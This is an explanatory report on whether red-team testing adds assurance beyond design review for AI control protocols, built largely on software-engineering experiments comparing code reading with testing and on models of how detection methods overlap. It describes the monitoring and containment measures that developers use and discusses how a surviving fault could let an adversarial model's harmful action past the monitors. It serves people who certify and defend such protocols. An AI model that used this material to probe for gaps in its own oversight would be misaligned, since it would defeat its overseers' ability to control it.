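# How much assurance red-team testing adds over design review for AI control protocols

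## What are design review, red-team testing and an AI control protocol?

An AI control protocol is a set of monitoring and containment measures around an AI model, designed to prevent serious harm even if the model tries to cause it. The measures are meant to make a harmful action fail or to let someone notice it in time to stop it. Design review and red-team testing are two ways to check whether a protocol works. In a design review, experts judge the protocol by reading its design, its documents and the argument for its safety, without running anything. In red-team testing, people or programs act as the adversary and try to make the running system fail.

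A certifier is the person or body that must approve a protocol before anyone relies on it. Suppose a certifier has a written design and safety argument, and experts have read both, raised objections and received answers. A red team is available, but using it would take weeks of skilled work, require a faithful copy of the system to attack, and probably cause a delay. The certifier needs to know what red-team testing would add to the evidence already available.

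AI developers already face versions of this decision. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels needs a residual risk assessment, which draws on threat modelling (working out how harm could come about) and on tests such as red teaming. It also needs a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before the model goes to outside users or into high-risk internal use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers' frameworks commonly require a risk analysis or a safety case at this stage, "often informed by red-teaming". This work can also hold up development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause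 in part of the company's training, during which it hardened and red-teamed its research environments and extended its monitoring.

### What a control protocol contains

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses "control" in its old engineering sense of managing a running system so that it does what its operators want, usually through a loop of monitoring and intervention. A description of a control protocol has to cover what gets checked, who checks it, what happens after an alarm, and what the model cannot reach. At OpenAI, automated monitors examine what models do with their tools and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The most serious alarms page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within thirty minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI also isolates riskier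 work from the internet. Google lists similar measures: limits on what the model can do, monitoring with escalation, and auditing.

These measures guard against what OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Designers usually layer the measures so that if one fails, another still holds. This only helps if the layers are independent, which is one of the things a certifier would want someone to check.

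A fault, or defect, is a flaw in a design, program or configuration that can make the system fail. A control protocol can have all three kinds. For example, its design may route an alarm to a team that nobody staffs at night, a program may drop records when traffic is heavy, and the configuration may still include a permission that somebody meant to remove last month. A careful reader can spot the alarm fault in the written design, but the leftover permission may not appear in any document.

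### Reading

An inspection is a structured reading of a document or program to find faults. The classic procedure comes from IBM, where Fagan described it in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). Fagan had worked in hardware, where engineers made every effort to find errors early because, as he later recalled, an error in silicon meant scrapping the pieces, fixing the design and running the batch again. He applied the same approach to programs, where by his figures repairing an error early cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much as repairing it late.

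Fagan thought a good inspection team had four members. The moderator, a competent programmer who preferably comes from an unrelated project, leads the team and is responsible for follow-up. The designer produced the design, the coder turns it into a program, and the tester writes or runs the tests. Work starts with an overview for the whole group. Each member then studies the documents alone, using a checklist of clues and a ranking of the error types found most often in recent inspections. At the meeting a reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the design aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others ask questions, pursuing each only until they recognise an error. The moderator notes the error's type and severity before the reading continues. The team does not look for solutions during the meeting, because Fagan thought teams worked best with one objective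 at a time. Afterwards the author fixes the errors, and the moderator confirms that every one is resolved. If the fixes changed more than five percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again. Sessions last two hours at most, since error detection declines after that. For systems programming, the whole process took 90 to 100 person-hours.

This involves much more than having experts read the design. Fagan contrasted it with the walk-through, a looser meeting in which whoever wrote the material leads, the group discusses design alternatives as well as errors, and nobody has a fixed role or a checklist. In his study, the inspected sample had 38 percent fewer errors in later testing than a walk-through sample. The figure comes from one company, and he offered it as an illustration, not a general rate. Still, a certifier told that a protocol passed design review has reason to ask what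 kind of review it was.

Fagan also measured inspection by dividing the number of errors it found by the number in the product beforehand. He called the result error detection efficiency. This report will usually use "effectiveness" for the share of existing faults that a method finds. In one of his cases, an insurance company's program of 4,439 statements, inspections found 38 of the 46 known errors per thousand statements, or 82 percent. Unit testing and the preparation for the acceptance test together found the other eight per thousand, and the acceptance test itself and six months of use found none. The true percentage was lower if the program also held errors that nobody found.

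Design review is broader than inspection and has no standard procedure. The experts may ask whether the scheme could work if its builders carried it out perfectly, which a line-by-line search for errors can easily miss. When the main document is a safety case, reviewers judge an argument and look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt one of its steps or a piece of its evidence. OpenAI commits to listing some defeaters in advance, by including in its justification for accepting a risk the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may stop holding. In a review of a Google DeepMind safety case, Barrett (2026) says the purpose of outside review is to test whether the argument holds and to give decision-makers grounds for trust beyond the developer's word.

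Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a review of this kind. For some of its risk reports, outside reviewers receive the report, can expect answers to follow-up questions, and have thirty days to publish their view of whether the information is sufficient, whether the reasoning is sound and where they disagree. Anthropic treats this as an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. One of Anthropic's risk reports has sections on monitoring internal use, monitoring proposed code changes, security monitoring and responding to what the monitoring finds. Those sections describe how the monitors should work, but someone has to inspect the monitors in use to find out whether they match the description.

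### Running

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and comparing what happens with what should have happened. Methods differ mainly in where the inputs come from. In functional testing, the tester derives them from the specification. In structural testing, the tester derives them from the program text, aiming to execute every statement or every branch. In adversarial testing, the tester chooses inputs as an opponent would. Red-team testing is adversarial, and so is penetration testing, in which authorised experts or AI systems simulate attacks on a computer system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. A red team has a goal, such as getting a forbidden action past the safeguards, and considerable freedom in how to achieve it.

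Testers can also measure how good their tests are. In mutation analysis, they insert many small artificial faults into a program and count how many the tests detect.

The certifier wants to know her red team's added yield, which is the share of all the original faults that a second method finds after the first has missed them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a protocol has 100 faults and the design review finds 60 of them. A red team working independently finds 30, of which 20 are already on the reviewers' list. The red team's effectiveness is 30 percent, but its added yield is only 10 percent. With the same 60 and 30, the added yield could be anything from zero to 30 percent, depending on how much the two lists overlap.

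### Finding faults and gaining confidence

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) separates the two goals of testing: to improve a program by finding its faults, and to learn how reliable the program already is. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (1996), call the first role obvious and the second less so. The second matters most to a certifier, who needs assurance, meaning justified confidence that a stated safety claim is true.

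A method can do well at finding faults and badly at lowering the failure rate, or the reverse. Suppose a program has 21 faults. One makes it fail on one ordinary request in a thousand, the other twenty each make it fail on one request in a million, and no request triggers two faults at once. The first tester has an excellent checklist of odd and extreme cases, and he finds all twenty rare faults but misses the common one. His effectiveness is 20 out of 21, about 95 percent, but his work only lowers the failure rate from 1,020 per million requests to 1,000, which no user will notice.

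The second tester has no checklist and runs 3,000 requests picked at random from ordinary use. Her chance of finding the common fault is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, and she will probably find none of the others. That would be one of the 21 faults, an effectiveness of just under 5 percent, but repairing it would cut the failure rate from 1,020 per million to 20.

After the repair, she runs 3,000 fresh requests and none fail. If the program still failed at least once in a thousand requests, she would have at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so she has decent evidence that the failure rate is now below one in a thousand. The first tester can't make a comparable claim from his twenty finds, because he picked his cases for their oddness and can infer little from them about ordinary use.

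Frankl and colleagues reach the same conclusion through a more general probabilistic analysis. A technique that readily detects "small" faults may leave a less reliable program than one that is worse at finding faults overall but catches some large ones. In their models, neither kind of testing is always better. The second tester in the example did well because she weighted faults by how often ordinary use triggers them. That weighting doesn't carry over to a control protocol, because an adversary who knew of a one-in-a-million request that triggers a fault would send it.

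Finding many errors in a design review doesn't by itself justify confidence in the design either. Fagan reasons that if inspections find half the errors, and one has just found 10 in a module, about 10 remain. By the same reasoning, if it had found 40, about 40 would remain. A long list of findings may mean that the reviewers were thorough or that the design was poor, and the certifier can't tell which from the length of the list alone.

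A null result is a test or red-team exercise that finds no failure. It gives the developer nothing to repair, so it can be useful only by increasing confidence in the system tested. How much confidence it justifies depends on how likely the exercise was to expose a failure if one existed. Frankl and colleagues therefore allow that the testing method most likely to produce at least one failure may be the best guide to when testing can stop. Testing cannot prove that a program is free of faults unless it tries every possible input. Bertolino and Strigini add that testers often use an arbitrary process to infer future reliability from a finite series of results.

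### Why the evidence comes from software

Software engineering has the longest record of experiments in which people read and ran the same programs, with faults that the experimenters knew about. Knowing the faults matters because without an agreed list, nobody can say what share of them a method found. Such a list is hard to establish outside the laboratory. Frankl and colleagues point out that in practice a fault is whatever somebody changed to make a failure stop, and that two debugging teams given the same program might produce different lists. Omissions are especially difficult because reasonable programmers disagree about what the missing piece should have been. Experimenters who plant the faults or settle the list beforehand can calculate the share that each method finds.

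Nobody has such a record for control protocols. Developers have published safety frameworks only since 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that outside assessment of developers' compliance is limited, with no standardised external audits. A certifier can't look up how many faults the reviewers of earlier protocols missed, or how many of those a red team later caught.

Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006), in *What do we know about Defect Detection Methods?*, compared software inspection with testing across twelve studies, ten of them experiments, and found the results often inconclusive. They recommended inspecting requirements and designs, and testing code. A control protocol includes both written rules about who responds to what and the programs that enforce them, so both recommendations apply.

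## Which finds more faults, reading a system or running it?

Since the early 1970s, researchers have compared how many faults people find by reading a program and by running it. In some studies the readers found more, in others the testers did, and in others there was no clear difference. The results vary with the kinds of faults in the program, how long people have to look, and what counts as finding a fault. These reasons are useful to a certifier because she can check most of them for her own system.

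Much of the research on this question builds on *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985), an experiment that compared one way of reading code with two ways of testing it. Later groups reused its design with other programs and participants.

### Basili and Selby's experiment

Basili and Selby ran the experiment three times. The participants were 29 advanced students at the University of Maryland in 1982, 13 more in 1983, and 32 professionals in 1984. The professionals came from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and Computer Sciences Corporation. They developed ground support software for satellites and had ten years of experience on average.

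There were four small programs: a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list-handling routines, and a program that maintained a bibliographic database. The longest had 365 lines, and together they contained 34 faults. All the faults in the database program and the list routines were mistakes the programmers had made. The other two programs had a mix of real and planted faults.

Each person worked on three programs and used a different technique on each, so one very good programmer could not tilt the result towards a single technique. The techniques were:

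- **Code reading by stepwise abstraction.** The reader starts with the smallest pieces of the program, works out what each one does, and combines these into a description of what the whole program does. The reader then compares that description with the specification and never runs anything.
- **Functional testing.** Working from the specification alone, the tester divides the possible inputs into classes that the program ought to treat alike, picks cases from each class and from the boundaries between them, runs the cases and checks the outputs.
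- **Structural testing.** The tester writes cases from the program text until every statement has run at least once. Only then does he get the specification, which he uses to check the outputs he has already collected.

Among the professionals, readers found 16.0 percentage points more of a program's faults than the average for the two kinds of tester (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 22.1). Functional testers found 11.2 points more than structural testers, so reading was only about 10 points ahead of functional testing but about 22 ahead of structural. Readers were also quicker, finding 3.3 faults per hour against about 1.8 for either kind of tester. NASA's report on the experiment, *A comparison of software verification techniques* (1985), gives the same ranking, with reading best at detecting errors and also cheapest.

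The professionals mostly used functional testing in their own work, and they told Basili and Selby that they thought it was the most effective of the three techniques. The programs also had no comments, which made them harder to read. Both should have put reading at a disadvantage, so its lead is more impressive than it looks from the number alone. But a person can read 365 lines closely in an afternoon, and few systems that need a certifier are that short.

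The students' results were less favourable to reading. In the 1982 group, readers and functional testers did about equally well, and both found about 13 percentage points more of the faults than structural testers. In the small 1983 group, the techniques did not differ significantly. Across all 74 people, readers found on average 54 percent of the faults, functional testers 55 percent and structural testers 41 percent. So the evidence that reading beats functional testing comes only from the 32 professionals.

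Even for the professionals, the program mattered more than the technique. They found on average 5.2 of the 7 faults in the list routines, or 75 percent, but only 3.4 of the 12 in the database program, or 28 percent. That 46-point gap is more than twice the gap between reading and structural testing. Individuals varied even more, from people who found every fault in a program to people who found none.

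### Which faults each technique found

Basili and Selby sorted the 34 faults into six types. An interface fault occurs when one part of a program rests on a wrong assumption about another. A control fault sends the program down the wrong path for some input. Computation faults produce a wrong value, initialisation faults set a wrong starting value, and data faults misuse a data structure. The only cosmetic fault was a spelling mistake in an error message. The table gives the average percentage of each type that people found. The scanned copy of the report is hard to read in places, but Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, reprints the figures for the six types as percentages missed, and the two sets agree.

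| Type of fault | Number of faults | Found by reading (%) | Found by functional testing (%) | Found by structural testing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 13 | 47 | 31 | 25 |
| Computation | 8 | 71 | 64 | 59 |
| Control | 7 | 43 | 67 | 49 |
| Data | 3 | 21 | 28 | 27 |
| Initialisation | 2 | 65 | 75 | 46 |
| Cosmetic | 1 | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 34 | 54 | 55 | 41 |

Readers were clearly better at finding interface faults, and functional testers at finding control faults. Basili and Selby think reading works well for interface faults because the reader has to put the parts together to describe the whole. They had expected structural testing to do well on control faults, since the tester chooses cases by following paths through the program, but functional testing did better there too.

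The overall ranking therefore depends on which faults happen to be in the programs. If we weight each row of the table by its number of faults, reading finds 49 percent of the 34 faults and functional testing finds 48 percent. (Both figures are lower than in the bottom row because the database program had the most faults and people found the smallest share of them.) Now suppose the programs had contained 13 control faults and 7 interface faults instead of the reverse, and people had been just as good at finding each type. Reading would still find 49 percent, but functional testing would find 54 percent.

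### Failures that nobody noticed

A tester can miss a fault because his test cases never make the program fail, or because he does not notice when it does. Basili and Selby's software secretly saved every input the testers submitted, so they could later work out which failures had appeared in the output and tell the two cases apart.

On average, the test cases exposed 68 percent of a program's faults, and the testers reported 70.3 percent of those. So they found about 48 percent of all the faults, which is also the average of the two testing columns in the table. If the testers had noticed every failure their test cases produced, they would have found about 68 percent of the faults, well ahead of the readers.

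In the most extreme case, nearly three quarters of the testers who worked on one program had a misspelled error message, "word to long", in their output and didn't report it. Some may have thought it too trivial to mention. But testers also missed about a fifth of the control faults in the same way, and those faults made the program behave incorrectly.

Running more of the program would not have solved this problem. The testers' cases executed 97 percent of the statements on average, and the percentage executed did not correlate with the number of faults found. A red team should have somebody go back through the records of attacks that seemed to fail, because an action may have got past a monitor without the attacker realising it.

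### How well people judged their own work

After each session, Basili and Selby asked the professionals what percentage of the faults they thought they had found. On average, they estimated about 75 percent but had found about 50 percent.

Readers were the best judges of how many of the faults they had found. Their estimates correlated with their results at 0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation, compared with 0.57 for structural testers. For functional testers there was no correlation, so those who thought they had found nearly everything were no more likely to have done so than those who thought they had missed a lot.

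The correlation of 0.79 shows that readers could tell a good session from a bad one, but not that their estimates were accurate. If every reader had guessed exactly 25 points too high, the correlation would have been perfect. Readers could presumably judge their sessions because they knew which parts of the program they had failed to understand, so a certifier might give some weight to a reviewer who says she couldn't understand one part of a design. The certifier should give much less weight to a tester's feeling that the testing was thorough.

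### Experiments with other results

Hetzel had reached a different conclusion in his doctoral research at the University of North Carolina in the 1970s. By Basili and Selby's account, he compared functional testing, reading, and a mixture of techniques he called selective testing, and found that the first and last did equally well and reading did worse. Basili and Selby point out that Hetzel's readers used a different method from stepwise abstraction. That may explain the different result, but if so, the effectiveness of reading depends on the method used and can't be judged for reading as a whole.

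Kamsties and Lott repeated the Maryland experiment in Germany in 1994 and 1995, with undergraduates and C programs. *Efficiency of Software Testing Techniques* (Gómez, Cortés-Verdín and Pardo, 2017) reports that the three techniques did not differ significantly in the percentage of defects they revealed. Functional testing seemed to be the fastest way to detect defects, while readers seemed to need the least time to locate the causes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, by Roper, Wood and Miller, describes a British repeat with 47 students. It also found the techniques broadly similar, and their ranking depended on the program and its faults.

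Runeson and Andrews (2003), in *Detection or isolation of defects?*, found that testing detected more faults than inspection. Thirty students at Washington State University inspected one C program and tested another, each with about 200 lines and nine faults. They inspected by working through usage scenarios and tested by trying to make the program take every branch. On average, they detected 3.27 faults by testing and 2.43 by inspection. If the two methods were equally good, a difference that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

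The inspectors could identify the underlying fault in about 90 percent of the cases they detected, compared with about 80 percent for the testers. This is expected, because an inspector who notices a fault is already looking at the line that contains it, whereas a tester has seen only a wrong output and still has to find the cause.

Two later experiments show how fragile such a result can be. *Variation Factors in the Design and Analysis of Replicated Controlled Experiments* (Runeson, Stefik and Andrews, 2014) describes a 2005 repeat at the same university, with the same programs, instructions and experimenters. The 14 students whose results counted found, on average, 3.00 faults by testing and 2.93 by inspection, a negligible difference. In 2008 another group ran a version in Finland with 22 student interns, new programs, planted faults and a looser form of inspection. Testing had done better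 in 2003, but here testers found an average of 0.82 of nine faults and inspectors found 2.46.

In the largest set of repeats, by contrast, testing was more effective than reading. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, ran the experiment eight times at three universities in Spain and one in Uruguay, with 455 students in all. Functional testing had an average effectiveness of 79 percent, structural testing 78 percent and reading 47 percent. Six of the eight runs included reading, and it came last in all six.

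### Why the results disagree

Part of the gap in the Spanish and Uruguayan results comes from the scoring. Juristo and colleagues gave testers credit for writing a test case that would expose a fault, whether or not they noticed the failure. The Uruguayan students had no computers and never ran their test cases. Readers got credit only for faults they reported. This scoring was sensible for studying the techniques themselves, but it leaves out the step of noticing failures, where Basili and Selby's testers missed 30 percent of the faults they had exposed. If the later students overlooked visible failures at the same rate, their 79 percent would fall to about 55, and testing's lead over reading would shrink from 32 points to 8.

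That calculation borrows a rate from different people working on different programs, so it gives only a rough estimate of the effect, which probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Gómez and colleagues list an earlier experiment from Madrid that counted the participants who detected each defect, and reading came last there too. They found eight different measures of effectiveness across the 17 experiments they list. Some count failures that people saw, some count failures that people could have seen, and some count faults that people traced to a cause.

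Experimenters also have to decide what to do about false alarms. In the experiments at Washington State and in Finland, participants reported roughly as many false alarms as real faults, and the researchers removed the false alarms before counting. In certification, someone has to investigate each of those reports, so a method that produces many of them takes more work than its score reflects.

The time people spent is another reason. In 2003 the testers at Washington State took 115 minutes on average and the inspectors 105, so part of the testers' advantage may have come from the extra ten minutes. Their lead in faults found per hour was not statistically significant. In the 2005 repeat, testers chose to spend 152 minutes and inspectors only 93. Both groups found the same number of faults, so the inspectors found significantly more per hour. The Finnish experimenters enforced a two-hour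 limit. Runeson, Stefik and Andrews concluded that the time people spent seemed to matter much more than the other factors in their experiments. A certifier with a fixed budget cares about faults found per week of expert work, while one with a fixed deadline cares about the total found by that date, so they may favour different methods.

The participants' skill and circumstances also varied. Basili and Selby's most experienced professionals found 5.0 faults per program and the least experienced found 3.9. In Uruguay, where the students had done little programming, structural testing did worse than functional testing, probably because structural testers have to understand program text. Juristo and colleagues suspected that limited training and low motivation lowered the scores at two of the Spanish sites, and that working in pairs may have partly offset this at one of them. In most of these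 experiments people worked alone, whereas Fagan's inspections at IBM used a team of four with assigned roles, so a student reading a program listing alone is a poor substitute for that kind of review.

Some differences have no known explanation. Juristo and colleagues used two similar programs, each managing a data structure. Reading was almost as good as testing on one and much worse on the other, and they couldn't find out why. They had also planted Basili and Selby's types of fault in every program, and found that two faults of the same type could behave quite differently. A fault that was easy to find in one run might be hard to find in the next. So the six types in the table above are a rough guide at best, and there is no reason to expect the percentages to hold for another system.

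Sorting the faults instead by whether each testing technique could, in principle, find them works much better. Researchers planted faults on this basis in a 2005 experiment with 46 students in Madrid. Apa, Dieste and colleagues (2014) describe the results and repeat part of the experiment in *Effectiveness for detecting faults within and outside the scope of testing techniques*.

Suppose a programmer forgets to write a feature that the specification requires. Functional testing should find the omission, because the tester derives a case from each requirement and the case for the missing feature will fail. Structural testing will probably miss it, because there is no code to exercise. If the programmer instead adds something that isn't in the specification, structural testing should find it, because the tester tries to take every branch and will eventually run the extra code. Functional testing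 will probably miss the addition, because no requirement covers it.

Functional testers in Madrid found 79 percent of the faults that their technique could reach and 14 percent of the others. Structural testers found 68 percent and 29 percent. Readers, who could in principle have found any of the faults, found about 54 percent. So reading did worse than a testing technique aimed at the fault and much better than one aimed at other faults. When Apa and colleagues repeated the two kinds of testing with 23 master's students in Ecuador, functional testers found only 45 percent of the faults within their technique's reach, and structural testers found only 32 percent. Functional testing was again ahead on the faults within each technique's reach, and structural testing was again ahead on the faults outside it.

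Whether a fault was within the technique's reach made a difference of 65 points for the functional testers in Madrid. Switching between reading and testing made a difference of 16 points for Basili and Selby's professionals and 32 points for Juristo and colleagues' students, even with the generous scoring. It is therefore more useful to know which faults a method can reach than whether people call it a review or a test.

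### Averages over many studies

Wagner averaged the available figures from a review of 68 papers and found a mean effectiveness of 50 percent for testing and 34 percent for inspection. The 16-point gap is the same size as the one among Basili and Selby's professionals, but in the opposite direction.

I would not read much into either the size or the direction of Wagner's gap, since

 the inspection figures and the testing figures come mostly from different studies, with different programs, people and faults. Wagner also gave every data point equal weight, whether it came from one experiment or was already an average of several. He offers the results as rules of thumb for planning and doesn't claim to have tested which method is better.

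The ranges are more informative, with testing finding 7 to 89 percent of the faults and inspection 8.5 to 93 percent. A certifier who knows only that somebody inspected a system can't tell whether they probably found most of the faults or hardly any. Wagner suggests that staff experience explains some of the spread. He cites an estimate by Jones, a specialist in software measurement, that most forms of testing find less than 30 percent of the faults when untrained generalists do the work, while a professional group can find more than 35 percent at each stage and 80 percent over a series of stages.

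Wagner's figures also support what Runeson and Andrews found about locating causes. Repairing a fault took 1.9 hours of staff time on average after an inspection and 8 hours after a test. The difference is partly because testing tends to come later, when repairs are harder, and partly because testers have to work out what went wrong.

Programs can do some of the reading too. Wagner and his colleagues tried three tools that scan program text for suspicious patterns without running it. The tools found 81 percent of the known defects in several projects, but only 22 percent of the most severe ones, and on average two thirds of their warnings were false. Certifiers care mainly about severe defects, so the 22 percent matters more to them than the 81 percent.

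All the people in these experiments worked without AI. AI systems can now read program text and write tests much faster than a student, so the old figures for faults per hour are a poor guide to how long it takes to find faults today. The experiments also can't show whether AI reviewers tend to miss the same faults as human reviewers.

Neither method reliably finds more faults than the other, and each misses many when used alone. In Basili and Selby's experiment, the average reader and the average functional tester each missed nearly half the faults. Even the 79 percent reported by Juristo and colleagues, which counts failures whether or not anyone noticed them, leaves about one fault in five undetected.

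The 2006 survey by Runeson and colleagues advises inspecting designs and testing code, based on similarly mixed results. One reason for this advice is that people can read a design before there is anything to run. Another is that the experiments on program text leave out faults in the specification. Basili and Selby's participants all treated the specification as correct and looked for places where the program departed from it. If the specification of a control protocol omits who responds to an alarm at night, a tester who checks the system against that specification will find nothing wrong. A design reviewer might spot the omission, but these experiments provide no estimate of how often.

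## How much does a second method find after the first?

A certifier whose experts have reviewed a design needs to know what faults red-team testing would find that the experts missed. This depends on how many faults the red team finds and how many of those the experts had already found.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, modelled this overlap mathematically and applied the model to an experiment on railway signalling programs. They borrowed the idea from research on having several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that the versions will fail on different inputs. Experiments showed that the versions often fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for every team. In a flight control program, for example, landing in turbulent wind shear is harder to get right than level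 flight in calm air. Littlewood and colleagues reasoned that faults also differ in how hard they are to find.

### The difficulty function

For each method, the model assigns every fault a probability that one application of the method misses it. One application might be a review by one team, or a fixed number of test cases. A method's difficulty function is the set of these probabilities for all faults. A fault with a value of 0.1 is easy to find with that method, and one with a value of 1 is impossible to find with it.

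The average of these values over all the faults is the share of faults that one application can be expected to leave behind. Effectiveness is one minus that average. (If some faults occur more often than others, they get more weight in the average.)

Two of the faults from the start of this report are an alarm that goes to a team with nobody on duty at night and a permission that somebody meant to remove. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a design review misses the alarm fault with probability 0.2 and the permission fault with probability 0.8. On average it misses half of these faults, so its effectiveness is 50 percent.

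### Reviewing twice

Suppose a second, equally good team reviews the same design without seeing the first team's findings. Both teams miss the alarm fault with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the permission fault with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so on average 34 percent of the faults remain. If the second team found half of the faults the first team missed, only 25 percent would remain. It finds fewer because the fault left over is usually the permission fault, which reviewers are bad at finding.

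If r is the probability that a review misses a given fault, the share that survives two reviews is

average of r² = (average of r)² + variance of r.

In the example, this is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. The variance measures how much the difficulty of finding a fault differs from fault to fault. Unless every fault is equally hard to find, the variance is positive, and treating repeated reviews as independent overestimates how many faults they will find. The error grows with repetition. If reviews were independent, about 0.1 percent of the faults would survive ten of them, but in the example about 5 percent survive, nearly all of it due to the permission fault.

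### Changing the method

Suppose the certifier has the system tested instead, and the test misses the alarm fault with probability 0.8 and the permission fault with probability 0.2, the reverse of the review's probabilities. The test is also 50 percent effective. Both methods miss each fault with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so 16 percent of the faults are left, compared with 34 percent after two reviews.

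If t is the probability that a test misses a given fault, the share that survives one review and one test is

average of r × t = (average of r) × (average of t) + covariance of r and t.

The covariance is negative when faults that are hard for reviewers tend to be easy for testers, and the combination then does better than independence predicts. It is positive when the same faults are hard for both methods. If the test in the example had exactly the same difficulties as the review, it would leave 34 percent, the same as a second review would.

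The formula assumes that the test is equally likely to miss a given fault whether or not the review missed it. This assumption can fail, for example, when testers have read the review report. They may concentrate on the parts that worried the reviewers and neglect the rest, or they may use the report to look where the reviewers did not.

Littlewood and colleagues also proved that if two reviews would leave as many faults as two tests, one review and one test leave no more faults than either pair, and strictly fewer unless the methods have identical difficulties. The square (r − t)² is never negative, so its average isn't either. Multiplying it out shows that the average of r² plus the average of t² is at least twice the average of r × t. The result holds even if the covariance is positive.

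A review and a test can miss more faults than two reviews, even if the two methods are equally good when used once. Suppose reviewers miss the alarm fault with probability 0.4 and the permission fault with probability 0.6, while testers miss them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Both methods miss half the faults on average. Two reviews miss 26 percent, but a review and a test miss 28 percent, because the permission fault is hard for both and even harder for the testers. In general, using one of each method is sure to beat the worse of the two plans that repeat a method, but it can do worse than the better one.

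The theorem extends to more methods. If three methods are equally effective and a certifier can run five rounds in total, she should use two of the methods twice and the third once. The same results hold if she weights each fault by how often it causes a failure instead of counting all faults equally.

### The railway signalling experiment

Psychologists who observed contractors verifying signalling programs noticed that people checking the program text tended to find different faults from people running functional tests. The psychologists couldn't tell whether the methods caused this difference, because the contractors' staff and projects also differed, and the checkers and testers did not work independently of each other.

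The psychologists therefore simulated both tasks in the laboratory. They recruited 88 computer science students, taught them all the principles of railway signalling, and trained half of them to check program text and half to test. Each student then applied one method to two programs, each with eight planted faults of kinds seen at the contractors' sites. The analysis covers 27 checkers and 36 testers. (Littlewood and colleagues leave the reasons for the exclusions to other papers.)

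The share of people who missed each fault estimates its difficulty. The table below shows these shares for Program 2. The last two columns show products of these shares, which estimate how often the fault would be missed in two rounds of work by different people.

| Fault in Program 2 | Missed by checkers (%) | Missed by testers (%) | Survives two checks (%) | Survives a check and a test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
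| 1 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 81 | 28 | 66 | 23 |
| 3 | 59 | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| 4 | 15 | 94 | 2 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 | 28 | 20 | 12 |
| 6 | 30 | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| 7 | 22 | 81 | 5 | 18 |
| 8 | 78 | 28 | 60 | 22 |
| Average | 44 | 49 | 25 | 18 |

Checkers rarely missed fault 4, which almost every tester missed. Most checkers missed faults 2 and 8, which most testers found. The covariance for Program 2 is therefore negative. In Program 1 it is slightly positive, so the two methods together did slightly worse than independence predicts. The next table gives the share of faults left in each program and in the two combined.

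| Work done | Left in Program 1 (%) | Left in Program 2 (%) | Left overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 41.2 | 44.0 | 42.6 |
| One test | 47.2 | 49.3 | 48.3 |
| Two checks | 23.5 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| Two tests | 28.2 | 32.9 | 30.6 |
| One check and one test | 19.9 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| One check and one test, if independent | 19.4 | 21.7 | 20.6 |

One check leaves 42.6 percent of the faults. Adding a test lowers that to 18.9 percent, a drop of 23.7 percentage points, while adding a second check lowers it to 24.4 percent, a drop of 18.2 points. Most of the test's gain would therefore have come from any second round of work, and only 5.5 points come from changing the method.

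Testing finds fewer faults than checking in a fresh program, but more of the faults that an earlier check missed. In a fresh program, a check finds 57 percent of the faults and a test finds 52 percent. Of the faults left after a check, a second check finds only 43 percent, while a test finds 56 percent.

Someone who knew only the average effectiveness of each method and assumed independence would have expected a second check to leave 18.1 percent of the faults and a test to leave 20.6 percent. They would therefore have wrongly chosen the second check.

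### How far to trust the 5.5 points

The advantage of switching methods depends on four of the sixteen faults, two in each program. About four fifths of the checkers missed each of these faults, but most testers found them. On the other twelve faults, a second check would do better than a test, leaving 12 percent undetected rather than 17.5 percent.

If we treat the sixteen faults as a random sample of the faults such programs might contain, the standard error of the 5.5 points is about 5.4 points. The true advantage could easily be zero or twice as large, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a test after a check finds more than a second check would. The test's 23.7-point gain over a single check has a similar standard error and is clearly above zero, which is good evidence that a test after a check finds a lot.

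Squaring the checkers' miss rates also introduces a small bias, because it amounts to drawing two checkers at random from the 27, and the same person can be drawn twice. Correcting for this lowers the share that both checks miss by 0.7 points, which reduces the advantage of changing the method from 5.5 points to 4.8.

Nobody in the experiment checked a program that someone else then tested. The figures for two rounds come from multiplying the results of separate groups, so they rely on the model's assumption that the rounds don't influence each other. The participants were also students who had just learned the task, and professionals might miss different problems.

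The choice of faults probably makes testing look less useful than it would be on a real system, because the psychologists planted only faults that either method could find. No number of reviewers reading the documents can find a leftover permission that appears in none of them, so r is 1 for such a fault. Review can also find faults that testing misses, since a tester who works from a specification won't notice that the specification itself is wrong.

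Finally, nobody was trying to exploit the faults. The students looked for mistakes in a fixed program, and the score did not depend on which faults they missed. A certifier of a control protocol has more reason to worry about the remaining faults.

### When one surviving fault is enough

The average share of faults left is a natural measure if each fault does a little damage. But in a control protocol, a single surviving fault may be enough for an adversary to get a harmful action past the monitoring. In that case, the certifier cares about the probability that no fault survives.

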